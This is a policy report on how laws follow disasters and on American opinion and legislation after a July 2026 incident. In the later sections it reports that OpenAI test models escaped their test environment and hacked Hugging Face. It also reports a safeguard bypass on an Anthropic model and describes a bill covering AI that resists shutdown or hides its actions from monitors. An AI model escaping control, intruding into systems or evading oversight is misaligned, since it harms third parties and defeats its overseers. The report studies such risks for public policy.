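After the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the nuclear industry made most of the changes. President Carter announced the Kemeny Commission eight days after the accident began, and it made 44 recommendations. *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004), a history sponsored by the NRC, reports that the White House staff and the agencies concerned fully endorsed 38 of them.

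The inquiry blamed people more than equipment. Operators were poorly trained and were confused by dozens of alarms that weren't ranked by importance, and neither the manufacturer nor the NRC had acted on earlier warnings. In 1977 a very similar failure had begun at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, but an operator closed a valve in time. The industry could have learned the same lesson from that incident without a national scare, but nobody effectively warned other plants.

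The commission wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners. Carter's advisers thought this would make regulation more political, and key members of Congress did not support it. Carter instead strengthened the chairman's powers and removed the sitting chairman. The commission also considered recommending a halt to new construction permits, but the proposal narrowly failed to win a majority.

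Without waiting for Congress, the NRC stopped issuing licences while it studied the accident, installed direct telephone lines to every plant, expanded its programme of resident inspectors and tightened the licensing of senior operators. In August 1980 it ruled that no new plant could get an operating licence without a satisfactory emergency plan, which meant that states and local governments could block a plant by refusing to help write the plan. Opponents of the requirement had foreseen this, but in July 1979 the Senate had narrowly defeated three attempts to let the NRC supply a plan itself.

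The industry also set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It opened in January 1980 with an annual budget of $11 million and plans for 200 staff. Its founders wanted to make plants safer and to limit the government's role in managing them. The institute inspects plants, rates them against common standards and presses the executives of weak performers to improve, an approach one scholar called "management by embarrassment".

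Embarrassment works in this industry because an accident at one plant can harm every other owner. The NRC's power to close plants also helped. In 1987 the NRC discovered that operators at the Peach Bottom reactor in Pennsylvania routinely slept on duty. It shut the plant for two years, while the institute pressed the company's board into replacing its chief executive.

Many of these reforms have lasted for decades. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, last reviewed in October 2025, lists at least two resident inspectors for every plant, emergency drills several times a year and a duty to report significant events immediately. The NRC is praising its own work, but outsiders can easily check the inspectors and drills.

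### Chemicals, oil, reactors and aircraft

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by an affiliate of the American company Union Carbide, leaked toxic gas and killed thousands of people. The following August, a leak from Union Carbide's own plant in West Virginia sent more than 100 people to hospital, which made it harder to treat Bhopal as a foreign problem. Several states already required companies to disclose their chemicals. A 1986 federal law then required companies to tell local emergency planners what chemicals they stored and to publish what they released. Chemical companies had resisted wide disclosure, but the public inventory of toxic releases is still in use.

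When the Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska in March 1989, Congress had been arguing about oil spills since the 1970s. A main dispute was whether a federal law should override stricter state laws on liability, as oil and shipping companies wanted. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 let the states keep their own rules. It also increased shipowners' liability and phased out single-hulled tankers over the next 25 years. The long timetable reduced the cost to the industry, and the last of those tankers left American service on schedule in 2015.

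Deepwater Horizon spilled far more oil but led to much less legislation. The Obama administration broke up the Minerals Management Service, which had both collected drilling royalties and policed safety. By October 2011 separate bureaus handled leasing and safety. Congress passed a law in 2012 to send most of the civil fines to the Gulf states, but did not raise the $75 million limit on an offshore operator's liability for damages. Balleisen asked in 2014 whether the whole response amounted to "limited/cosmetic change". That description seems fair for what Congress did but too harsh for the separation of leasing and safety, which removed a conflict of interest and was still in place ten years later.

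Timing may explain part of the difference between the two spills. Unfinished bills die at the end of each two-year Congress. The Exxon Valdez ran aground with 21 months left, while the Deepwater Horizon exploded with less than nine. The House passed a broad drilling bill in July 2010 by 209 votes to 193, but the Senate did not vote on it. Republicans won the House in November, and the bill expired when that Congress ended.

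Germany acted fastest after Fukushima because it was returning to an earlier policy. A 2002 law had set out a phase-out of nuclear power, and Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only months before Fukushima. The government shut the oldest reactors within days of the accident, and in June 2011 parliament voted by a large majority to close the rest by the end of 2022. The power companies sued, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis.

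After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan kept its reactors but replaced the agency that supervised them, which had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The new Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is still the regulator, opened in September 2012 with the power to make owners of existing reactors meet stricter standards before restarting them.

Congress expanded manufacturers' role in certifying their own aircraft in a law enacted on 5 October 2018, 24 days before the first 737 MAX crash. A second MAX crashed the following March, bringing the death toll to 346. Regulators grounded the aircraft within days, but it took Congress 21 months from the second crash to pass a law that tightened supervision of company staff who certify aircraft and made manufacturers disclose safety-critical information, such as changes to flight-control software. By then the Federal Aviation Administration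 had already cleared the MAX to fly again. It is too early to judge the later law over ten years.

### Two failures that produced no major law

In September 2017 the credit-reporting company Equifax announced that hackers had stolen personal data on more than 140 million Americans. Congressional committees held hearings, and members of both parties criticised the company. Equifax later agreed to pay up to $700 million to settle claims by regulators and consumers. In May 2018 Congress passed a law that mainly loosened bank regulation but also let people freeze their credit files for free. It did not pass a general law on how companies must protect personal data.

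Having a proposal ready was evidently not enough. Congress had considered data-security bills for more than a decade before the breach, but they stalled, partly over whether federal law should override state law, which had also held up the oil bills. An oil spill can make that kind of disagreement seem petty. A data breach is less likely to do so, because it produces no pictures and most victims never find out whether it harmed them.

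On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. A company executive apologised to a House subcommittee that September, but Congress passed no law on software updates in the following year. CrowdStrike had withdrawn the update within hours and soon explained the error, so many people probably thought the problem was solved. The company had also made an honest mistake, which left no convincing villain to blame.

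The CrowdStrike outage did not produce a new law, even though almost everyone heard about it and it caused billions of dollars in damage. This is some evidence that an AI failure might not produce one either. But there was no well-known bill for the outage's victims to support, and the disruption was mostly over within days.

### Whether rules written after accidents are worse

Critics say legislators write bad rules when they are rushed and the public is frightened. A January 2026 article, *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, calls the 1962 drug law a prime example of "crisis-driven regulatory panic". The article mainly criticizes animal testing. Thalidomide does not cause birth defects when given to pregnant rats and mice, the usual laboratory animals, so tests on them could have wrongly cleared the drug.

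The complaint about rats and mice is a good one, but panic explains only part of the drug law passed after the thalidomide disaster. The requirement to prove that drugs work came out of hearings that started in 1959, before the disaster was known, and it led to the randomised trials on which drug approval still depends. The animal tests respond more directly to thalidomide but have proved less useful over time, so rules copied from the details of the last accident may be the more worrying kind.

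Klumpp's side also argued that people die when approval of a useful drug is delayed. Nobody can identify the patients who died waiting, so these deaths get less attention than birth defects. The new trials were expensive, and companies had less reason to develop drugs for rare diseases. In 1983 Congress created special incentives for those drugs.

Investigations can help legislators avoid such mistakes, but only if they finish before the laws are written. The Scholars Strategy Network points out that the US government launched the Department of Homeland Security two days before it established the commission to investigate the attacks of September 11. Birkland (2009) notes that the country had just remade its emergency management system after those attacks when it failed to cope with Hurricane Katrina. He doubts that officials always learn the "correct" lessons from a disaster. Balleisen suggests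 that governments consider creating a permanent, independent body to investigate crises, like the one that investigates American plane crashes.

The record after Three Mile Island is more favourable. American reactors produced power between 50% and 60% of the time in the 1970s, and 70% of the time a decade later. Emergency shutdowns and workers' exposure to radiation fell from the mid-1980s. Walker credits the reforms, although operators would probably have improved somewhat with experience anyway. The new rules also added to the cost of building plants. Owners had cancelled 28 plants by early 1985, but weak demand for electricity, high interest rates and shoddy construction contributed too.

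None of this shows that rules written in calm times are better than rules written after accidents. Testing that would require comparing the two kinds on the same subject, and most of the evidence here comes from individual cases. The 2018 aviation law is a reason for some caution, since Congress wrote it without the pressure of a recent crash and had to correct it two years later.

### What later governments reversed

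Most later reversals changed details but kept the main institutions. In 1987 the NRC amended its emergency-planning rule so that it could accept a power company's own plan if local officials refused to cooperate. In 2006 the Environmental Protection Agency let companies report less about some toxic releases, and Congress restored the old requirement in 2009. In December 2022, sixty years after the thalidomide law, Congress allowed drug companies to replace animal tests with other methods.

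That same month, Congress also waived a deadline in the 2020 aviation law that would have forced Boeing to redesign the cockpit alerts on two new versions of the MAX. It accepted smaller safety improvements instead. In Japan, a law passed after Fukushima limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of 20 years. In 2023 parliament let owners exclude the years their reactors had spent idle when counting toward these limits. Both changes came several years after the accident, when delay had become expensive for the companies affected.

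Agency rules are easier to undo than laws, because a new administration can change them without a vote in Congress. In 2016, six years after Deepwater Horizon, the Obama administration issued stricter rules for preventing blowouts in offshore wells. The Trump administration relaxed them in 2019, and the Biden administration restored some of them in 2023.

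## Public opinion after the AI incident of July 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the break-in the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found from its own models.

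If Slovic is right, such an incident should alarm people even when it injures nobody, because it looks like a loss of control. It was a weaker focusing event than an oil spill by Birkland's definition, because the companies involved knew about it before the public did. Polls from the following months allow only a rough check on its effect, partly because a second shock came within seven weeks.

### How many people had heard of it

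No national pollster appears to have asked Americans whether they knew about the incident. The best evidence comes from focus groups that Engagious held on 13 and 20 August, in which most participants had not heard of it. Focus groups are too small and unrepresentative to provide a national percentage. By contrast, 97% of people in France had heard of the Three Mile Island accident.

One reason may be that AI was already constantly in the news. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 76% of 1,320 American adults surveyed had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, much the same as in the spring. The survey ended on 19 July, two days before the disclosure. People may easily have missed another alarming story about AI, as Kingdon's findings would suggest.

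### The warnings of September

The second shock came from people who build the technology. On Sunday 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" given the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Two days later, Jacob Coxon announced that he was resigning from Anthropic. Huamani (2026) reports that he had spent three years doing research at the two companies and thought neither was acting responsibly.

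Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time senior people who still worked at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Sam Altman had also just described AI as entering a frightening phase (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) examines why the story spread so much further than earlier ones.

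The nuclear engineers' resignations of 1976 had no clear effect on American polls. The September warnings had a better chance of changing public opinion because the companies' leaders largely agreed with the man who was leaving.

The two shocks were also connected. Nolan reports that the summer's incidents had unsettled researchers at the labs. If so, the July incident may have affected many Americans indirectly, through the alarm of researchers who understood it better.

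### Questions that pollsters repeated

According to Our World in Data, most surveys on AI measure opinion at a single point in time, and comparable long-run data are rare. The table below lists the survey questions that come closest to a before-and-after comparison.

Pew Research Center, YouGov and AP-NORC asked whether AI was advancing too quickly. The February figure comes from Pew's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and the May figure from an Economist/YouGov poll described in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). YouGov (2026) asked again within a week of the disclosure, polling 1,559 people. The October figure comes from an AP-NORC poll described in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

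Each of the other rows comes from a single source, either Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg survey, or Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator is a progressive pollster, which matters more for the level of its figures than for changes in them.

| Question | Before 21 July | Late July and August | September | October |
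|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly | 63% (Pew Research Center, February); 71% (Economist/YouGov, May) | 63% (YouGov, 25–27 July) | – | 64% (AP-NORC, published 8 October) |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | About the same (March) | – | 53% (published 30 September) | – |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 65% (February–March); 68% (June–July) | – | – | – |
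| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 60% (December 2025) | – | – | 66% |
| AI is among the top five priorities for the president and Congress (Navigator Research) | 7% (December 2025) | 11% | 16% | 21% |

The first row shows no sign that the incident made people more worried about the pace of AI. The share who thought it too fast was 63% in both February and the week after the disclosure, and 64% in the poll published in October. If anything, the figure fell between May and July. But the May question may have been worded differently, and the four polls gave undecided people different answer options, so small differences between them mean little.

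Quinnipiac's question about whether AI is good or bad for people's own lives is a cleaner test, because the firm asked it in March and again in a poll it released after both shocks. The answers hardly changed, so these opinions evidently did not depend much on what happened to Hugging Face or on researchers' views about the end of the world.

Support for regulation rose from 60% to 66% in Navigator's polls. That is slightly more than chance would explain in polls of the usual size, so the increase was probably real, though perhaps small. But the earlier poll was taken in December, more than seven months before the incident, and Annenberg's figures suggest that support was already edging up. Among the 1,241 people Annenberg interviewed in both the spring and the early summer, the share who said government had done too little rose by 3.4 points, with a margin of error of plus or minus 3.7 points.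 If answers to Navigator's question shifted similarly, a good part of its 6-point rise may have come before July.

### Polls that only look like reactions

Several polls published after the disclosure measured opinion from before it. Annenberg published its results on 10 August, but its last interview was three weeks earlier, before the disclosure. Gallup (2026), with Bentley University, reported that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good had risen from 31% to 39% in a year. Semafor covered that result by 29 July, eight days after the disclosure, and a large survey usually takes longer than that to conduct and analyse, so the interviews almost certainly came first.

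The Gallup result reported that week is evidence that opinion was turning against AI regardless of the incident, although the headline could easily be mistaken for a reaction to it. The figure had been 40% in 2023, so Americans' views of AI had improved for two years and then worsened again.

*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a Rutgers survey, found that 59% of respondents wanted strict regulation of AI and 25% wanted minimal regulation. Its interviews ran from 5 July to 1 August, so the overall figures combine responses from before and after the disclosure and can't be used as a baseline or as a measure of the public's reaction.

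Researchers could also compare the people Rutgers questioned before and after the disclosure, as Vogl did for Fukushima. If the 5,154 respondents answered at an even rate, about 2,900 did so before 21 July and 2,200 from that day on, enough to detect a shift of about 3 points in support for strict regulation. Early respondents may differ from late ones, but this would still be the most direct test of the incident's effect on support for rules, and the September warnings could not have influenced the answers.

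### The issue became more important to people

The clearest change is in how much AI matters to voters politically. Before the summer, many Americans expected terrible things of AI but did not treat it as a political priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June. In that poll, 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% listed it as one of their top two issues.

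Navigator instead asks people for their top five issues, so its figures are higher and can be compared only with each other. The share who picked AI rose from 7% in December to 21% in early October. With samples of about 1,000, a change of roughly 3 points between two readings could be chance, but all three changes between consecutive readings were larger than that.

The share rose much faster after August. It rose by 4 points from December to August, or half a point a month, and by 10 points from August to October, or 5 points a month. The incident became public before the August reading. Even if it caused all of the first 4 points, the next 10 came later, around the time of the staff warnings or after them.

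That does not rule out a delayed effect. OpenAI added to its account of the incident in August and September, and Engagious says that its full extent became known only between the July and August sessions Engagious held. Opinion also kept shifting after the Gulf oil spill and Fukushima as news about them continued. Navigator's September reading may include interviews from before the warnings, in which case other causes would account for more of the increase.

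AI is still far from being a leading issue. In October it ranked level with crime and taxes, while 61% of respondents chose inflation, 44% jobs and the economy, and 41% healthcare. Members of Congress would have good reason to take an interest in AI based on these figures, but more reason to focus on inflation.

None of these series has a November reading yet, so it is too early to tell how much of the change has lasted. Salience was still rising in early October, eleven weeks after the disclosure and four weeks after Coxon's resignation. The persistence formula can't be applied yet because it compares the peak with a later reading, and the latest reading is the highest so far.

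How much of the increase appears to last will also depend on the baseline. If Navigator's next poll puts AI at 14%, half of the 14-point increase since December would remain, but only 3 of the 10 points gained since August, or 30%. August is the better baseline for judging the September warnings, and December is better for judging the year as a whole, but neither isolates the July incident. Downs would expect a decline once the dramatic news stops.

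### Fear of extinction since 2023

YouGov has asked since 2023 how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In its first large poll, of 20,810 adults in April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% that November (YouGov, 2023) and had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024 (MarketingProfs), a drop too large to be chance.

Concern then began to rise, and later in 2025 YouGov found that it had increased since March. In March 2026, YouGov asked a slightly different question, and 41% said they were concerned that "a technology" would end humanity. The increase therefore began well before the Hugging Face incident, and its timing matches Gallup's finding that Americans became more negative about AI after 2025.

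The national figures combine different trends among liberals and conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Even if YouGov had surveyed only 300 liberals each time, chance could explain no more than 8 points of the 19-point rise.

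This comparison covers three years, so it can't show what happened between July and September. Some of the split existed before the incident. In the March 2026 survey, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were already concerned about technology ending humanity.

The level of fear that polls find depends heavily on their wording. In the Quinnipiac poll released on 30 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) had reported a lower figure two weeks earlier. Both are far above the 27% of voters in June who thought extinction *likely*. A question about concern counts both people who think a disaster is probable and people who think it would be so bad that even a small chance of it matters, so the gap does not mean that fear nearly tripled over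 the summer.

### Does fear divide the parties more than rules do?

In YouGov's polling, liberals and conservatives now differ by 17 points on whether to worry about extinction from AI. Majorities of Democrats (74%), independents (56%) and Republicans (61%) wanted more regulation in Navigator's October poll, but the 13-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is not much smaller than the gap on extinction.

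The comparison is unfair because it sets a change over three years against a single measurement, and ideological groups against parties. Liberals and conservatives usually disagree more than Democrats and Republicans do, because both parties contain moderates. The next table puts the available questions side by side and adds YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll from 18 to 21 September.

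| Question and date | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Worry* | | | |
| Concerned that a technology will end humanity (YouGov, March) | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov, July) | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov, September) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov, published September) | 61% (liberals) | 44% (conservatives) | 17 |
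| *Rules* | | | |
| Government has done too little (Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July) | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI needs strict regulation (Rutgers, July) | 62% | 57% | 5 |
| Want more regulation (Navigator Research, October) | 74% | 61% | 13 |

The gaps on worry range from 9 to 24 points and average about 16, while the gaps on rules range from 5 to 22 and average about 13. There are too few questions, from different pollsters and months, to draw conclusions from the difference in averages. The wording of a question affects the gap more than whether it is about worry or rules.

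The surveys do show a gap between Republicans' support for rules and their fear of AI. In all three, between 57% and 61% of Republicans supported tighter control of AI, but most of the fears were shared by fewer than half of Republicans or conservatives. (The figure for "very serious" is low partly because it counts only the strongest answer.) The exception was the pace of AI, which a majority of Republicans also thought too fast. Many Republicans evidently want rules for reasons other than fear of extinction. This agrees with Engagious' focus groups, where people backed specific measures whether or not they feared catastrophe.

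The gap on Annenberg's question may reflect feelings about the government as much as about AI. Supporters of the party out of power are more willing to criticise the government by saying it has done too little. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. Rutgers found that between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, the share confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, while overall confidence barely moved.

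Between those two surveys the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. The parties' judgements of the government had also switched between Hurricane Katrina and the Gulf oil spill, when the presidency changed parties too. The growing fear among liberals may be part of the same pattern, in which case it reflects the change of president more than anything AI did.

Support for rules was bipartisan before July and still was in October, but it is not clear whether the incident changed the partisan gap. In Annenberg's surveys, the gap went from 24 to 22 points between spring and early summer, before the disclosure. A September 2024 YouGov poll, listed by the advocacy group Public Citizen, found that 83% of Kamala Harris's supporters and 66% of Donald Trump's wanted more regulation of the AI industry, a gap of 17 points. Navigator's 13-point gap is a little smaller, but its question was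 different.

### What people want from the rules

Support for rules was very high in polls taken after the warnings. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% favoured making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. In June, Verasight had already found 89% support for publishing safety tests, so support on such questions had little room to rise after either shock.

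Questions about slowing down are more informative because they involve a tradeoff. Quinnipiac found that 47% wanted AI companies to slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported on 18 September that Americans preferred slowing AI to stopping it. Most Americans had taken a similar view of nuclear power after Three Mile Island.

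Most people who like AI want more regulation too. In Navigator's poll, 62% of frequent users did, and so did 57% of those who said they loved the technology. They may not trust the companies to supervise themselves. When Navigator asked people to name the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% AI companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

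Although the incident involved AI systems acting on their own, Quinnipiac found that 52% of voters were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Rules aimed at runaway systems may therefore not address most voters' main concern.

### Jobs, data centres and the midterms

The largest documented change in American opinion on AI in 2026 happened before the incident. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, with increases of 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. Electricity bills were a major reason. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI, while 21% named job losses. Support for a local data centre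 fell from 37% to 23% if it added $5 a month to the respondent's energy bill.

Fear of job losses had also been growing. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, and the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%. CBS News (2026) found in May that 65% expected fewer jobs. In the same poll, people who doubted the government's policy were especially likely to expect job losses (CBS News, *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, 2026). People who told Navigator in October that AI should be a priority could have been thinking of their electricity bills or of losing their jobs.

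Navigator asked which concerns mattered most, and 44% of respondents put safety and security among their top two, compared with 35% each for the economy and society. But the safety and security category combined cyberattacks, scams and dangerous weapons with AI threatening humanity, so the result doesn't show how many people feared a runaway system rather than, for example, voice-cloning scams.

The campaign for the November midterm elections took place in the same months. Campaigns draw attention to the issues candidates discuss, and Navigator's question is about what the president and Congress should do, which is also what campaigns are about. If salience falls in the winter, the end of the campaign and fading memory of the incident will both be possible explanations.

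Britain had no midterms, so its polling offers a partial check on whether American electoral politics explains the growing worry about AI. In September, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked its polling to that week's warnings about AI. If British worry rose recently, the midterms can't explain the rise, but news of the incident, the warnings and worries about jobs were also present in Britain, and any of them could.

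The staff warnings are the hardest influence to separate from the incident. On 28 July, AI company staff published a joint statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories. People polled from August onward may have heard about the incident, the statement or both.

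If the incident prompted some of the September warnings, then part of the warnings' effect on public opinion was also an effect of the incident. Its direct effect, on people who read the news about Hugging Face, looks small in every series that could have detected it. In that respect the incident resembles the Cruise injury more than Three Mile Island.

Another round of Annenberg interviews would help to show whether support for rules has changed since July. The last round ended on 19 July, two days before the disclosure, and 93% of the people interviewed in the spring took part again. A new round that asked the same people the same questions could detect a change of about 4 points. It would measure the combined effect of everything since the last round, and only the Rutgers interviews from the last days of July could show the effect of the incident alone.

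## What governments and AI companies did after July 2026

By early December 2026, four and a half months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Congress had passed none of the main AI safety bills it was considering. California had enacted two laws on outside checks of AI systems, the White House had collected promises from AI companies, and OpenAI had tightened its own procedures. Much of the government activity began before the incident and can't be credited to it.

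### Rules already in motion

In June, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which AI companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

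On 12 June the Commerce Department placed mandatory export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic said that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find and exploit security flaws. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later in June, and the models were available again by 1 July.

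The government had taken two leading models off the market, without any AI safety law, before anyone outside the companies involved could have heard of the Hugging Face incident. Lawfare's analysis treats the June order and the export controls together as a licensing system in practice.

In early August the government introduced a voluntary security review of advanced models, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). The review matches what the June order had called for, although its date makes it look like a reaction to July. Its terms are still secret. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that more than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked the White House to publish them, and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for them. In November, The Information reported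 that the administration was still refusing to release them.

### The kill switch bill

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu called the bill a response to a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails", in a post quoted in his office's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*.

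The sponsors of the "AI Kill Switch" bill had written it before the Hugging Face intrusion became public. The draft that Lieu posted is dated 13 July, as Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause on 21 July. The incident did not give the sponsors the idea for the bill, but it gave them an example and a large audience, and it may have hastened the bill's introduction.

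The draft text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system running, cut off its users and shut it down. It would also have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.

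An incident counts if a system resists a shutdown, hides its actions from monitors, pursues a goal its developers did not intend, or unexpectedly causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. The department could then order the company to limit the system or switch it off. The company could appeal, but asking the department to reconsider would not suspend the order. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an order, so a company with the minimum revenue of $500 million could lose all of it after defying an order for 25 days.

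The bill might not have applied to the incident its sponsors cited. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models broke out during an internal test. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* concludes that the incident may not qualify for a shutdown order. A lawyer could argue that it does, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the models had left that environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and one of the models was not yet on sale. The sponsors could have fixed this after 21 July, but the version they introduced still contains the exclusion.

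In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new members arrive in January. House Democrats had elected him chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post in the House.

### Bills on testing, disclosure and liability

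In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to create a Department of Energy programme that would test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control. Developers would have to take part before deploying a system. The bill as introduced defines deployment as giving people outside the company access, so this requirement would not have stopped an internal test like OpenAI's.

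In September the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote on the bill. In a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they wrote that recent hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubts about the danger. Hawley described the bill as a firmer version of the testing the administration was already doing informally.

The broadest proposal in the House comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They published a draft on 4 June that would have written existing federal programmes into law and overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year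 preemption of state laws*). The draft led to the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Obernolte and Trahan must have introduced it on 23 July or soon after, because the House numbers bills in order and the kill switch bill is H.R. 9917.

The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers publish safety frameworks, including information on whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. As introduced, it would also stop states from imposing new requirements for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which put off some Democrats and safety advocates. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would override only weaker state laws, but she had not released new bill text by late November. Congress settled a similar dispute over oil spills in the states' favour in 1990.

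In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, both Republicans. People who knew about the talks told Semafor that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was the main motive, LaCasse reports. But aides said the bill built on one that Klobuchar and Thune had got through committee in the previous Congress, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The senators had not published the text by mid-September, and Thune was unsure whether the bill would get "any traction".

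Hawley's proposed liability law has the closest link to the hacking incidents. On 10 September he wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to say that his subcommittee would investigate the company's part in the July attack and to ask 16 questions about it. On 29 September he announced a bill that would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill would also make clear that criminal hacking laws apply to a company or user who deploys an AI agent to commit a crime.

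He held a hearing the next day, described in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, warned that some criminal laws require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. He favoured strict liability, under which a victim does not have to prove that the developer was careless. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, recommended compulsory evaluations while companies are still developing models and using them internally. This would cover the stage when OpenAI's models escaped, which the kill switch bill may not cover.

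### Why Republican leaders opposed new rules

Speaker Mike Johnson, who largely controlled what the House voted on, thought that warnings about AI wiping out humanity were overstated. He said that companies could regulate themselves and that rushed legislation would make the country "lose the race to China". He thought Congress should handle AI as it had handled earlier technologies, without holding back American innovation. Republican senators Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa also stressed competition with China at Hawley's hearing.

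On 14 September, President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax". He found it suspicious that industry leaders would ask for rules that could bankrupt them. He also wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Trump was partly right about existing powers, as Anthropic's customers had learned in June. But export controls only restrict who may receive a technology. They do not require companies to test their models or report accidents, and an administration can choose not to use them.

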